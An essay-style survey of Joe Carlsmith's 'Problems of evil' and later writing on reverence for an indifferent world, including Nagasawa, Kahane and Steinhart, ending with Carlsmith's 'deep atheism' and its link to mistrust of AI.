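# Joe Carlsmith's "Problems of evil": relating to an indifferent world without God

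## The problem of evil, and why it might concern non-believers

*Problems of evil* is a 2021 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its title refers to an old problem in the philosophy of religion: why would a perfectly good and all-powerful God make a world with so much suffering? Carlsmith argues that a similar problem also troubles people who don't believe in such a God but feel reverence for reality as a whole.

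Carlsmith wrote the essay for his blog, Hands and Cities, and posted copies on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, where it appeared on 19 April 2021. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*, and worked for almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, largely on risks from advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced his move to the AI company, where he now helps write the "constitution" that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, reported that he still worked at Anthropic in October 2026.

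### The standard argument

Philosophers usually raise the problem against what Carlsmith calls a "three-O" God, one who is omnipotent, omniscient and omnibenevolent (wholly good). In this debate, "evil" includes suffering that nobody intends, such as a child's cancer, as well as deliberate harm, such as murder.

Michael Tooley gives the argument in its simplest form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil*. An omnipotent being could remove every evil, an omniscient being would know of every evil, and a morally perfect being would want every evil gone. Since evil exists, no being has all three attributes. This is the logical form of the problem, which J. L. Mackie defended in 1955, and it claims that God and evil cannot logically coexist. Its weak premise is that a morally perfect being would want every evil gone. Some goods may be impossible without some evil, or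 at least without the possibility of it. People develop courage by struggling against something, and on one view of free will even an omnipotent being cannot make people choose rightly while leaving them free. If any such good outweighs the evil that comes with it, a perfect being might permit that evil, which removes the contradiction.

Defenders of the evidential form grant that God and evil could coexist, but argue that the particular evils we find make God's existence unlikely. William Rowe built his version on two cases: a fawn that dies slowly after a forest fire, and a young girl who is raped, beaten and murdered. Rowe argued that no good we know of would justify an all-powerful being in permitting either, so probably no good at all would.

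A theodicy is an explanation of why a good God would permit evil, and believers have offered many. One LessWrong reader of Carlsmith's essay thought we could avoid the problem by dropping the claim that God is omnipotent. This helps less than it seems to because, as Tooley points out, even a god of quite modest power could have prevented many of the evils we know about, and a moderately good human with the same power would have done so.

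### Belief in God and love of God

Carlsmith finds the usual statement of the problem "too specific, and epistemic" because it concerns only what we should believe. He thinks evil also threatens a believer's love of God, and can do so without weakening their belief. As evidence, he cites two Christian writers and a Christian novelist's character.

David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox theologian, considers the problem of evil the weightiest argument against his faith, and he thinks it concerns God's goodness rather than God's existence. Theodicies disgust him. Carlsmith quotes him on Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who holds that suffering gives people opportunities for moral goodness. Hart replies that if this reasoning covers the Holocaust, God is evil. He had made the point at length after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, when fellow Christians wrote in to explain what purpose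 the disaster might serve. In his First Things essay *Tsunami and Theodicy*, he objected that such explanations turn every death from diphtheria and every death camp into a necessary step in God's plan, which makes the universe morally intelligible but leaves us with "a God rendered morally loathsome".

Hart still believes in God despite all this. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The Reason I'm Not an Atheist* (2026), he says he finds the philosophical arguments against atheism unanswerable. When the interview series Closer To Truth asked him about the argument from evil, he separated the two questions much as Carlsmith does. He said the argument fails as ontology (the theory of what exists) but succeeds "at the level of devotion and moral theology", and that he sometimes finds it convincing himself.

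The second example is C. S. Lewis. Before his conversion, Lewis took the pain in the world as evidence that no good spirit was behind it. Much later his wife died of cancer, and the journals he kept afterward became *A Grief Observed*. Materialism does not tempt him there. If it were true, he writes, death would at least be a way out. He fears something worse, that there is a God and we are "rats in a laboratory".

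In the chapter "Rebellion" of Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan Karamazov tells his devout brother Alyosha true stories of cruelty to children. Parents lock a five-year-old girl in an outhouse at night, her mouth full of excrement. A landowner's dogs tear an eight-year-old serf boy to pieces. Ivan grants that at the end of time everyone may see why this had to happen, that the boy's mother may embrace his torturer, and that he himself may join in praising God's justice, but he does not want to. He accepts God and "most respectfully" returns his ticket to heaven. Trakakis (2021), in *And therefore I hasten to return*, traces the gesture to Schiller's poem "Resignation", whose speaker hands back to eternity, unopened, a contract for happiness. Trakakis also cites a commentator who held that Ivan's speech ended attempts to justify evil by its outcome. That is an exaggeration, since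 philosophers went on making such attempts, but Ivan's name is still the standard one for a certain revulsion at them. In *Ricoeur on the Problem with "the Problem of Evil"*, the philosopher James K. A. Smith (2021) complained that some academic treatments of evil are "ghoulish" and bring out the Ivan Karamazov in him.

Ivan supports Carlsmith's claim better than Lewis or Hart does. Lewis's crisis is still partly about belief. He asks what reason we have to think God good and answers that the evidence points the other way, which is the evidential argument directed only at God's goodness. Hart, too, told his interviewer that evil might rule out large parts of the usual picture of God. A critic could fairly say that both men lost confidence in the proposition "God is good", and that their love weakened as a result. Ivan concedes in advance that the explanation exists and that it will convince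 him, but he refuses anyway, so no further information could answer him.

Ivan's refusal raises a moral question, whether one may decently accept happiness that depends on the torture of one child. People can give reasons on either side, so the refusal is more than a mood. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher who himself finds most theodicies "tepid, shallow and ultimately frivolous", has suggested that people still troubled by particular evils after the logic is settled need "pastoral care" more than philosophy. In a 2024 paper for the Aristotelian Society, the philosopher Daniel Watts rejects this division between philosophy and pastoral care. He argues that the problem has an ethical side which logic and epistemology can't remove, and that someone can seriously challenge religious belief on ethical grounds. Ivan's speech suits Watts's view better than Plantinga's.

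### The appeal to mystery

Many believers reply that God has reasons, and that we should not expect to know them. The Book of Job is the classic source. Job is "perfect and upright", and the devil wagers that Job's righteousness depends on his good fortune. God lets the devil kill Job's children, servants and livestock and cover his body with boils. Job at first blesses God's name and later complains. When God finally answers, out of a whirlwind, he gives no reasons and instead asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

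Philosophers sometimes illustrate the same thought with chess. If Garry Kasparov makes a move that looks terrible to you, you should conclude that you have missed something. Carlsmith replies that this works only if you already know Kasparov is playing. If the player might instead be a machine that picks moves at random, bad-looking moves are evidence that it is the machine, and that evidence grows as the player loses the queen and rooks with no hint of a strategy.

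Suppose, for illustration, that a bad-looking move is four times as likely to come from the machine as from Kasparov. Each such move then multiplies the odds in the machine's favour by four, so ten of them multiply the odds by about a million. That would take a spectator from thousand-to-one odds that Kasparov is playing to about thousand-to-one odds that the machine is. The calculation treats each move as independent evidence. A defender of God will object to this assumption, because a deep sacrifice can require several bad-looking moves in a row, and human beings have seen only a little of the game.

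Paul Draper's version of the argument from evil, which he published in 1989, has the same structure. The part of the random machine goes to what he calls the Hypothesis of Indifference (HI): no nonhuman person, kind or cruel, is responsible for the nature or condition of sentient beings on earth. Let T be the claim that God exists, and O the observed pattern of pleasure and pain in humans and other animals, both the part that is biologically useful and the part with no known use. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence,

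Pr(HI | O) / Pr(T | O) = [Pr(HI) / Pr(T)] × [Pr(O | HI) / Pr(O | T)]

Draper argues that the last ratio is greater than one, because the pattern is more likely if indifference is true than if God exists. So if God's existence was no more probable than indifference to begin with, then given the pattern, God probably doesn't exist.

A believer can try to cancel that last ratio by proposing, as the blog post *Why There's Evil* does, that God deliberately placed us in an indifferent universe, perhaps for the sake of goods in an afterlife that nobody could guess at from seventy years of life. This kind of theism predicts the same evils that indifference does, so the evils no longer count against it. But it does worse on the other ratio, because "God exists and chose an indifferent universe for us" is a more specific claim than "God exists" and cannot start out more probable. How much less probable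 it is depends on the original question of whether a good God would make such a choice.

Rowe's argument addresses the appeal to mystery more directly. Plantinga objected that we can infer "no good justifies this" from "no good we know of justifies this" only if we have reason to think we would know of such a good. Rowe answered that we reason from the known to the unknown all the time, and that Plantinga's demand would make ordinary induction impossible. Tooley agrees with Rowe up to a point. He accepts that experience makes it unlikely that the next good we discover will justify the girl's murder, but there may be very many goods we have yet to discover, so we can't conclude that none of them will. God could therefore have a hidden plan, like the chess player's, but the believer has no reason to expect one unless other arguments have already shown that God exists.

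### A God beyond good

A more radical reply is that God's goodness may have nothing to do with our idea of it, so that we are like people judging a chess master's moves without knowing what counts as winning. In that case, things that look bad to us are not evidence against God's goodness, but a believer can no longer cite beauty or kindness as signs of God either.

Lewis objected to this line of argument. If God may judge good what we judge bad, then calling God good only means "God is we know not what", and an unknown quality gives nobody a moral reason to love or obey him.

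Carlsmith is not sure that Lewis is right, and offers a counterexample based on a suggestion from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone might be devoted to whoever plays for the true win conditions of chess, and assume that these are checkmate. If they then learned that chess has a completely different aim, they would transfer their devotion to a player who pursues that aim, although they could not have said beforehand what it was. So a person can be devoted to goodness, whatever it turns out to be, without knowing what it is.

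The example shows that such devotion is coherent, but it may not describe anyone's love of God. A person who cares about checkmate for its own sake will not switch, and Ivan cares about the little girl in this way. The example also assumes that a true win condition exists, independently of what any player wants. Carlsmith mentions the Euthyphro dilemma here, Plato's question whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or whether it is good because they love it. If it is good because they love it, whatever God plays for counts as winning, and devotion to the true win conditions becomes devotion to God no matter what he does. Carlsmith himself cannot easily assume that a true win condition exists because, as Sibarium reports, he has argued in several essays for moral anti-realism, which denies that anything is objectively right or wrong.

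Whether or not Lewis's argument succeeds, Carlsmith thinks the worry behind it is sound. If we remove enough of what we mean by goodness, the word "God" starts to lose its meaning. He sees this danger especially in apophatic theology, the tradition that speaks of God only by saying what God is not. He writes that it dominates the liberal academic theology he has encountered, though his acquaintance with that theology is some years old. The medieval mystic Meister Eckhart called God "a nothingness beyond being" and wrote that God is not good, "or else he could be better". The idea seems to be that anything good has a place on a scale, with room above it, and God has no place on any scale. Carlsmith thinks this is a terrible argument, and compares it to saying that pure black is not dark because otherwise it could be darker. Something at the top of a scale is still on the scale. But he takes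 seriously the broader position that we can say nothing about God, which would mean we cannot say that God is good.

Tooley notes that the problem of evil does not threaten a God who is simply "being itself", with no connection to power, knowledge or goodness, but that it is then hard to see why anyone should worship such a God or place any hope in him. Hart seeks a middle position. He keeps goodness in its familiar sense and denies that evil is any part of God's plan. In the death of a child, he sees the face of God's enemy. He traces evil to an ancient estrangement of creation from God, which he holds we cannot understand until it is healed. This does not explain why a good and all-powerful God would let the estrangement happen, and Hart admits that his faith might not satisfy Ivan.

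Carlsmith asks those who follow Eckhart what grounds reverence for God in a world like this one, if God is not good in any sense we can grasp. He thinks many people who reject theism face the same question, because what they revere is not so different from Eckhart's God. They may speak of the Absolute or the Ground of Being, names that don't imply goodness and can fit a wholly naturalistic picture of the world. So Carlsmith learns more about people's spiritual outlook by asking whether they think ultimate reality is in some sense good than by asking whether they believe in God. A person who holds reality itself sacred, with no creator behind it, does not have to explain why anyone permitted cancer, but still reveres a reality that includes it.

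## Can one revere reality as a whole, horrors included?

Popular science writers such as Richard Dawkins like to point out that atheists can feel awe at the stars. In *Problems of evil*, Carlsmith doubts that this puts them in the same position as Meister Eckhart, because someone can admire stars and flowers without having any attitude towards reality itself, which he calls the Real. He calls this difference "existential-ness", and an attitude has more of it the more of reality it is meant to take in.

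Carlsmith's example is a man suffering in a hospital. One person may see only that man's suffering. Another may see in it the sickness of a whole society and its history. A third may see "the poison of being itself", the helplessness of anything that exists at all. All three are looking at the same patient, but they differ in how much they think his suffering reveals.

Carlsmith calls the third attitude "existential negative", meaning horror at reality as a whole. "Existential positive" is the corresponding affirmation. His first example is Allen Ginsberg's declaration in a 1956 poem that "everything is holy". Ginsberg's list includes body parts that most people would call profane, because he is not picking out some things as holier than others. The second example comes from Hermann Hesse's novel *Siddhartha*. Govinda looks at his old friend Siddhartha and sees a stream of other faces: a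 dying carp, a newborn child about to cry, a murderer stabbing a man, and the same murderer kneeling as an executioner cuts off his head. Siddhartha's smile lies over all of them. Hesse's scene is more useful here because the smile plainly covers the killings too.

A secularist, in Carlsmith's sense, has neither attitude. Secularists value some arrangements of reality and hate others, but they are neutral toward reality in itself. They can still be passionate. Carlsmith cites a tweet by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who called himself spiritual in the sense that he wants to convert all the stars into machines for producing moral value.

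In his 2024 essay *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith arranges these attitudes on a line. At one end is the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who imagined humanity on an island of ignorance amid "black seas of infinity". At the other is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who looked at the same darkness with wonder. Secularism is in the middle. Carlsmith admits that one dimension may not be enough. Someone who enjoys their tea and never thinks about the cosmos is neutral about reality. A nihilist who has thought about all of it and found it meaningless is also neutral, but with far more existential-ness.

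### The argument in three premises

*Problems of evil* does not set out its argument in numbered steps. The following is a reconstruction.

1. Much non-theistic spirituality affirms reality as such, and not only the pleasant parts of it.
2. Such an affirmation covers genocide and disease, which are as real as anything else. If it is unconditional, it would cover even a hell world, the worst world possible.
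3. An affirmation has content only if it distinguishes what merits it from what does not.

If someone affirms reality unconditionally, the third premise implies that their affirmation has no content, which makes it hard to distinguish from nihilism. If they insist that it does have content, they seem to be calling genocide holy in the ordinary, approving sense. They can avoid both problems by making the affirmation conditional, so that they affirm this world but would not affirm a hell. But then their affirmation depends on what Carlsmith calls existential luck. A critic could repeat the devil's charge against Job, that his piety depends on his good fortune, to anyone who finds the universe sacred while living comfortably in it.

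Luck is the least damaging of these outcomes. Most of our attitudes toward things depend on what those things are like, and nobody thinks less of a happy marriage because the couple would have been unhappy with other people. Luck is a serious difficulty only for someone who claims that reality is holy whatever it contains. But accepting the role of luck solves only part of the problem, because a person who affirms the whole of this world still affirms a world with genocides in it.

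### Does anyone revere reality as such?

Several readers on LessWrong did not share the first premise. One commenter said the discussion felt like an internet thread about what a character in *The Lord of the Rings* would have done. Another defined religion as the belief that values are somehow built into the fundamental order of the universe, and thought the problem of evil concerns only people who believe this. This reader had never wondered whether they loved reality, and asked, "I'm stuck with reality, so why would it matter?"

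These readers are secularists in Carlsmith's sense, and he lists their position as one obvious response to the problem. They show that the argument doesn't apply to someone who never had the reverence, but they don't refute the premise, which is qualified by the word "much".

Carlsmith bases his case that other people do have this reverence mostly on how they talk and what they practise. Mystical traditions promise contact with something present everywhere, and describe that contact as joy or peace. He also cites the popular advice to be "present" and "aware", and asks why we shouldn't distract ourselves instead if reality is not in some sense good and paying attention to it brings no further benefit, such as calm or moral clarity.

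This argument is weaker than the examples from Ginsberg and Hesse. Many people meditate for those further benefits. Others value awareness for its own sake without valuing everything they become aware of. A historian, for example, may want to know the truth about a massacre without revering the massacre.

### Does the reverence have to cover the horrors?

Medieval theologians had a way to deny the second premise. They held that God is the source of everything real, so if any part of reality were bad, the badness would count against God. They concluded that evil is not real in itself but only an absence of good, a doctrine known as *privatio boni*. A non-theist could borrow this doctrine and say that reverence for everything real does not extend to evil, because evil is not real in itself.

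Carlsmith finds the doctrine unstable. In *The Great Divorce*, C. S. Lewis depicts hell as tiny and barely there, and Carlsmith points to the word "barely". If evil were not there at all, it could hardly play a part in the story. *What Evil Must Be in Order to Exist* makes the related objection that the doctrine relies on too demanding a concept of existence, under which only substances and what belongs to them can fully exist.

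The doctrine suits some evils better than others. It fits blindness, which is the absence of sight. A tumour is a growth rather than an absence, though a defender can reply that the bad part is the body's loss of healthy order. Pain is the hardest case. A stone lacks comfort as completely as a person in agony does, so agony must be more than a lack of comfort.

One LessWrong commenter preferred a Gnostic solution, in which our world is only a poor imitation of the Real, made by a "blind idiot god". This keeps the horrors out of what one reveres, but only by giving up reverence for our world. Ginsberg could not accept this, since he called skin and noses holy.

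Katja Grace suggests, in response to the hell world, that perhaps everything is holy in this world but not in some other world. Carlsmith extends the idea to a "holiness zombie" world, physically identical to ours but without the holiness. (The name comes from the philosophers' zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness.) Grace's suggestion is coherent and removes the commitment to revering hell, but it doesn't address the genocides in this world. The zombie world raises a further difficulty, because it would contain a Ginsberg who wrote the same poem for the same physical reasons and was wrong. Someone who thinks holiness can vary in this way needs to explain how they know which world they live in.

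### Can an affirmation of everything mean anything?

Non-dual teachings, which aim to overcome distinctions such as self and other, reject the third premise. Carlsmith quotes Rumi's lines about a field "beyond ideas of wrongdoing and rightdoing", and asks what would draw anyone to the field if it lay beyond good and bad. He suspects that people who praise what is "beyond good" often think of it as a superior kind of good, though they are entitled only to call it neither good nor bad. Some Buddhist teachers answer that people who see through such distinctions become more compassionate. Carlsmith says this may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and some Western Buddhists have lost confidence in it. The answer also depends on compassion being better than cruelty, a distinction the teaching was supposed to leave behind.

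A mystic can reply that the problem exists only in concepts and doesn't arise for someone who experiences holiness directly. Carlsmith thinks there is "at least something to this". An experience is not a claim, so it can't contradict anything. But a mystic who then tells other people that the world is holy has made a claim, and they may ask whether the cancer ward is holy too.

The third premise also has a problem, because a description can apply to everything and still be informative. "Everything is physical" is a substantial claim because it might have been false. Likewise, "everything is holy" is informative if things could have failed to be holy, as Grace suggests. So the premise counts against only the unconditional version, in which nothing could ever fail to be holy.

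Some attitudes seem to have content without depending on merit. Many people believe that every human being has dignity, murderers included, and this affects how they treat murderers without committing them to approving of murder. Carlsmith's proposal of mother love, which the child does not have to earn, relies on something similar. But dignity still distinguishes people from stones, while reverence for the Real covers everything and so has nothing to be contrasted with. Anyone who feels this reverence would have to say what it leads them to do differently.

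### What Carlsmith conceded in 2024

Carlsmith partly revised his view three years later. He now thinks that even spiritual people direct their reverence mainly at particular things, such as music, old abbeys and light in the trees, and not at greasy forks, haemorrhoids or the plaques in a diseased brain. When their reverence does extend through particular things to a larger whole, it cannot unconditionally mean that the whole is good, because the whole might have been terrible. He writes that spiritual people "don't, really, revere bare Being (hell has that)", but revere it in some particular form. In a footnote he compares this to unconditional love, which is mostly conditional too, and quotes Grace: "it is only conditions that separate me from the worms."

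This gives up the first premise in the form the argument needs. If few people affirm reality as such, few face the choice between praising genocide and saying nothing. The other two premises can still be true, but they describe a position that hardly anyone holds. Carlsmith has in effect accepted existential luck, at least for most of what people call spirituality. He mentions two exotic alternatives, a spirituality that finds some glory even in hell and one that denies a hell is truly possible, but he doesn't defend either.

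The concession brings Carlsmith closer to the secularists than his language suggests, since both now respond to what the world happens to be like. He still says that the Real does not strike him as neutral and that it has "some kind of shine and charge". He also argues that people revere the world in ways subtler than sorting it into good and bad parts. Whether this separates him from a secularist who loves many things in the world depends on what those ways are.

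### Nagasawa's problem of evil for atheists

Nagasawa (2024), in *The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion by another route. Loke (2025), in a review of the book, notes that two Christian philosophers had already raised a problem of evil for atheists in 2003. Prescott, in *The secular problem of evil*, had also argued that people who successfully look after their own basic interests are committed to a "good-enough world", and that the actual world is not one. Nagasawa develops the idea in more detail and claims that evil is a bigger problem for atheists than for believers.

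Carlsmith starts by taking God out of the standard problem of evil, which leaves an "axiological expectation mismatch" ("axiological" means concerning value). We expect the world to have some property and observe that it doesn't. Believers in a three-O God expect a world without evil and find one full of it, but people who don't believe in such a God can have expectations of the world too.

Nagasawa attributes to most atheists an expectation he calls "modest optimism". He begins with the thesis that the world is good and weakens it until nearly anyone could accept it. The final version is that, overall and fundamentally, the environment in which we exist is not bad. He uses "environment" because an atheist can't rule out distant galaxies full of misery, and "fundamentally" because a world made bad by freak accidents differs from an equally bad world whose basic workings guarantee that it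 is bad.

Modest optimism conflicts with the observation of "systemic evil". Natural selection guarantees pain for countless sentient animals, and our own existence depends on that process. Nagasawa objects to this biological system rather than to any particular earthquake or murder.

Some of Nagasawa's evidence that atheists are modest optimists is directly relevant, such as Dawkins's remark that he looks at the Milky Way and feels grateful to be alive. Nagasawa also relies on a large body of research showing that people underestimate their own risk of disease, crime and disaster. This bias disappeared after the 1989 earthquake in Northern California and had returned three months later. But someone can underestimate their own risk of cancer without judging that the environment is, on the whole, not bad. Nagasawa acknowledges that he knows of no study that tests optimism in the philosophical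 sense.

The gratitude that Dawkins describes raises an emotional form of the problem, the form closest to Carlsmith's. The problem is whether we can sincerely be glad to exist in this environment when so many animals had to die painfully to produce us. Nagasawa compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher Janna Thompson. Someone whose grandparents met only because of the Holocaust can be glad to be alive and still regret the Holocaust, because they can wish that they had come to exist in some other way. Nagasawa thinks this response doesn't work for natural selection, because wishing that there were no natural selection means wishing for different laws of nature, and so for a different environment from the one we were supposed to be grateful for.

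To explain why theists are better placed, Nagasawa imagines a painting in which yellow stands for what is good in our environment and grey for what is bad. The surface looks mostly yellow, but a thick grey layer beneath it represents natural selection. For an atheist, there are no more layers, but a theist can say that God and an afterlife form another yellow layer beneath the grey. Nagasawa adds that theists also believe in the natural world, so they can use any solution an atheist finds, while atheists cannot use solutions that need the supernatural. He concludes that atheists can at best do as well as theists.

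The philosopher Guy Kahane objected that an atheist who became a theist for this reason would be like a student who fails an exam and concludes that the teacher is conspiring against them. In his view, the atheist should instead conclude that things are worse than they had thought. Nagasawa replies that he is not arguing that theism is true, only that modest optimists have a better chance of defending their optimism if they are theists. He also grants that pessimism is a coherent way out, though probably only for atheists. So his comparison holds only for people who refuse to give up modest optimism.

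The borrowing argument also has a gap. Theists can borrow whatever an atheist adds to the picture, but not claims that depend on God's absence, such as the claim that nobody chose natural selection and nobody could have chosen anything better.

### Two replies to Nagasawa

*Selfish Comparative Optimism* (Sugeng 2025), which Sugeng wrote as an undergraduate at St Andrews, develops this difference in commitments. Theists must hold that the world is good overall, because a good God made it. An atheist can be glad to be alive without having a view about the cosmos, or can hold only that existing is better than not existing. Nagasawa had already answered a similar suggestion from Kahane by pointing to parents, who would be acting irrationally or even immorally if they brought children into an environment they believed to be bad. Sugeng replies that parents may be selfish, and that the environment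 they have in mind need not include the lives of hunted animals.

This changes the subject to some extent, since Nagasawa's thesis is about the environment we share, but it may still accurately describe what many grateful atheists believe. Sugeng also reverses the borrowing argument. Some theologians say that natural selection was the only way to produce creatures with selves and interests of their own, and an atheist can say the same without mentioning God. The explanation arguably works better for the atheist, who doesn't have to explain why an omnipotent being had only one way to do it. But an atheist can't borrow the idea that an afterlife makes up for suffering without believing in an afterlife.

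Steinhart (2025), in *The painful holiness of the real*, rejects the assumption that pain makes a world bad. He thinks that theists, pantheists and atheists can all understand the goodness of ultimate reality as holiness, which aims at intrinsic value, such as complexity and beauty, rather than happiness. In his view, evolution produces a great deal of intrinsic value and needs suffering to do it. When a hawk kills a rabbit, the hawk expresses a holy creative power and the rabbit's pain drives it to escape. Steinhart considers pain neither good nor evil. It protects living things, and people born unable to feel it usually die young from injuries they did not notice.

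Steinhart holds something close to Carlsmith's original first premise and accepts the consequences. His account explains why animals can feel pain, but it explains particular pains less well. Rowe's fawn gains nothing from its agony once it can no longer escape. Steinhart answers that the fawn, too, suffers for the sake of the whole. Ivan Karamazov refused to accept this kind of answer from God, and it is no easier to accept when it appeals to evolution instead. Steinhart's view also has a drawback for atheists, since he concedes that those who believe in this holy power have become pantheists.

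His paper also helps to show how Nagasawa's problem differs from Carlsmith's. A person can escape Nagasawa's problem by expecting less of the world, but lower expectations do not settle what attitude to take towards it, which is Carlsmith's concern. A secularist who thinks that life on Earth is on balance not bad faces Nagasawa's problem but has no reason to worry about Carlsmith's. Some pantheists face Carlsmith's problem but not Nagasawa's. Steinhart quotes one who worships the universe without expecting anything of it, and who says that pantheists don't have to explain evil because "the universe is what it is".

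## What an indifferent universe means for trust, and for fears about AI

Atheists more often say that the universe is indifferent. Carl Sagan called it "merely indifferent", and Richard Dawkins called nature "pitilessly indifferent". Kahane, in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, asks what this can mean. Taken literally, it means that the universe doesn't care about us, which is true but trivial, since the universe isn't the kind of thing that can care.

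Caring alone would not help much. Kahane imagines benevolent aliens who watch everything we do, grieve over our pains and cheer our successes. If they did nothing else, a child with cancer would be no better off, and we would still feel that something was wrong with the world. He concludes that people who complain of indifference are objecting to a mismatch between the world and value. Events follow physical laws, whether the results are good or bad.

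Indifferent causes can still produce good things. Natural selection has no aim, yet over time it has produced conscious animals, pleasure and eventually love. Under God or karma, good things would happen because they are good, whereas in our world some causes only tend to have good results, and they have terrible ones too. Kahane thinks people mind most that pointless suffering is common and that only luck protects anyone from it. If a child escaped harm through a long series of coincidences, we would be relieved, but we would still wish the child had been safe all along.

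### Is it a mistake to wish for a better universe?

Kahane argues that we should not wish for a universe without this mismatch, because such a universe could take only two forms and we have no good reason to want either.

In one form, every horror still happens but serves some higher good, as many theists believe of the actual world. An atheist who wishes for this is wishing that slavery and the Holocaust were justified. Kahane points out that when we wish the Holocaust had not happened, we are not wishing that Holocaust deniers were right. He also considers a good but weak god, who cannot prevent the horrors but makes up for them in an afterlife. Such a god would not require a new morality. But Kahane says the natural world would be as indifferent as before, and he doubts that a god too weak to stop a plague could provide eternal bliss.

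In the other form, the horrors never happen. But Hitler's rise depended on a long history of earlier wars and injustices, his victims' parents met in the course of that history, and our species exists because of natural selection. Without all this, neither we nor the victims would exist. So in Kahane's view, we could never have entered a world without the horrors, whereas Ivan Karamazov had a ticket to God's world and handed it back.

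This second argument shows less than Kahane wants. He admits that we still have an impersonal reason to prefer the better world, which would be far better even though it would be better for almost no one who actually exists. Such reasons are ordinary, as when people hope that life will be good in three hundred years, whoever is alive then.

Our own absence doesn't make the wish a mistake either. Kahane recommends wishing for realistic improvements instead, such as an earlier end to slavery. But by his own reasoning, ending slavery earlier would have changed who met whom, so hardly anyone alive today would have been born. If that wish is still acceptable, then we may wish for a world in which we don't exist.

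So the argument has to rest on the absence of the victims. If someone wishes a particular child had not suffered, a world in which that child never existed does not satisfy the wish. Some victims, though, would have been better off not existing. Kahane answers that few human lives are that bad, and that smaller changes would have helped those people more. But he accepts that many wild animals may have lives that contain more bad than good. A single caterpillar might have escaped its parasites by luck, but no small change would have spared animals in general, because their suffering comes from natural selection. It therefore seems reasonable to wish for a different universe, at least for their sake.

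### Deep atheism

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (January 2024), Carlsmith turned from whether people can revere an indifferent world to whether they can trust it. He kept terms from his 2021 essay, including existential-ness, the existential positive and secularism, and borrowed two from Chinese cosmology, using "yin" for receiving and letting go and "yang" for acting and controlling. Worship is mostly yin, and it comes more easily to people who think what they are opening themselves to is good.

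Carlsmith calls disbelief in a good creator "shallow atheism". What he calls "deep atheism" adds a basic mistrust of both Nature and intelligence as sources of goodness. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and a central figure among the "rationalists", a community that tries to reason more accurately. Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews, and when he rejected their God, he also lost trust in their judgement. He is similarly suspicious of teachers, traditions and institutions.

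Yudkowsky often writes about the brutality of nature, such as old elephants starving once their last set of teeth falls out. Another of his examples is less well supported. He wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for low population, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper and found that, on average, these beetles ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control group did. A commenter then quoted a passage from it reporting that some of the low-population groups did become more cannibalistic, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Cannibalism was one of several outcomes, as we would expect from an indifferent process rather than a malicious one.

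The attitude is clearest in the essay Yudkowsky wrote when his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. He writes that he felt no disbelief at the news because "I knew what kind of universe I lived in." His religious family had to suppose that a benevolent God had killed Yehuda. Yudkowsky would call the death evil if any mind had permitted it, but he thinks no mind did. He is still furious, and he wants to "remake the pattern of a world that permits this". Unlike Ivan, he has no God to return his ticket to, so he turns from protest to the yang response of changing the world.

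The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen discusses such experiences in *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), his response to Carlsmith. He observes that losing a child to cancer doesn't change a parent's estimate of child mortality, but it may change their whole stance towards the universe. He also thinks the name "deep atheism" is misleading, because a believer can have the same mistrust, as C. S. Lewis did for a time after his wife's death.

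### Why expect the world not to be good?

Carlsmith traces Yudkowsky's outlook to a combination of shallow atheism, scout mindset and a view about prior probabilities.

If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists is there for a good reason, even if nobody can see the reason. Shallow atheism removes this guarantee. Something real may still be good, but the fact that it is real gives us no reason to think so.

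Scout mindset is the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were. It stops people from believing in the guarantee merely because they want it. Carlsmith thinks deep atheists are wholly yin only in this respect, since they try to receive the evidence without pushing it in any direction.

This carries a risk. According to the Litany of Gendlin, a rationalist saying, people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. Carlsmith replies that they are enduring the facts but not yet the knowledge of the facts, and that knowledge has broken some people. Prescott goes further and argues that people must either stay ignorant of what the world is like or give up their basic interests.

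But scout mindset does not require mistrust. A scout could look at the evidence and conclude that their parents are sane and their government is competent. When Yudkowsky writes "You are not safe. Ever", he is making a claim about what the evidence shows, and other scouts may disagree with him.

The remaining ingredient is a prior, meaning how likely we think something is before we look at the evidence. If a million people could have committed a murder and we know nothing else, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being guilty. Carlsmith applies the same thought to goodness. Suppose you shake a box of sand and then guess whether the result is good. If only a sandcastle counts as good, it almost certainly isn't. If being bad also takes a special arrangement, such as a creature in pain, the result probably isn't bad either, because most arrangements are neither good nor bad.

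If one arrangement of the sand in a million is a castle, a person who thinks only a castle is good gives the box a one-in-a-million chance of being good, and a person who thinks anything except a castle is good gives it a 999,999-in-a-million chance. They agree about the sand and differ only in their ethics. People who think "good" just means "no suffering" are in the second person's position, because loose sand doesn't suffer. Carlsmith draws the odd conclusion that they are the optimists, "at least before looking around".

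Carlsmith himself says that looking at the world matters more than the prior. For example, most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but he has a car. Natural selection also tends to produce some of the things that Kahane counts as good, unlike shaking a box. It shaped what we care about too, so it is no coincidence that we value friendship and have friends nearby.

Nielsen draws a more hopeful outlook, which he calls "optimistic cosmism", from similar facts. The universe doesn't look after us, but creatures as small as humans can still understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe. A deep atheist can accept this too. The prior applies most strongly to things whose origins had little to do with human needs or values.

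### From indifferent nature to AI

Deep atheists mistrust intelligence, and so might mistrust an AI, because they think intelligence serves whatever values an agent already has. Hume called reason the slave of the passions. An agent can use intelligence to learn new facts or notice that two of its goals conflict, but on this view intelligence cannot create a goal from nothing.

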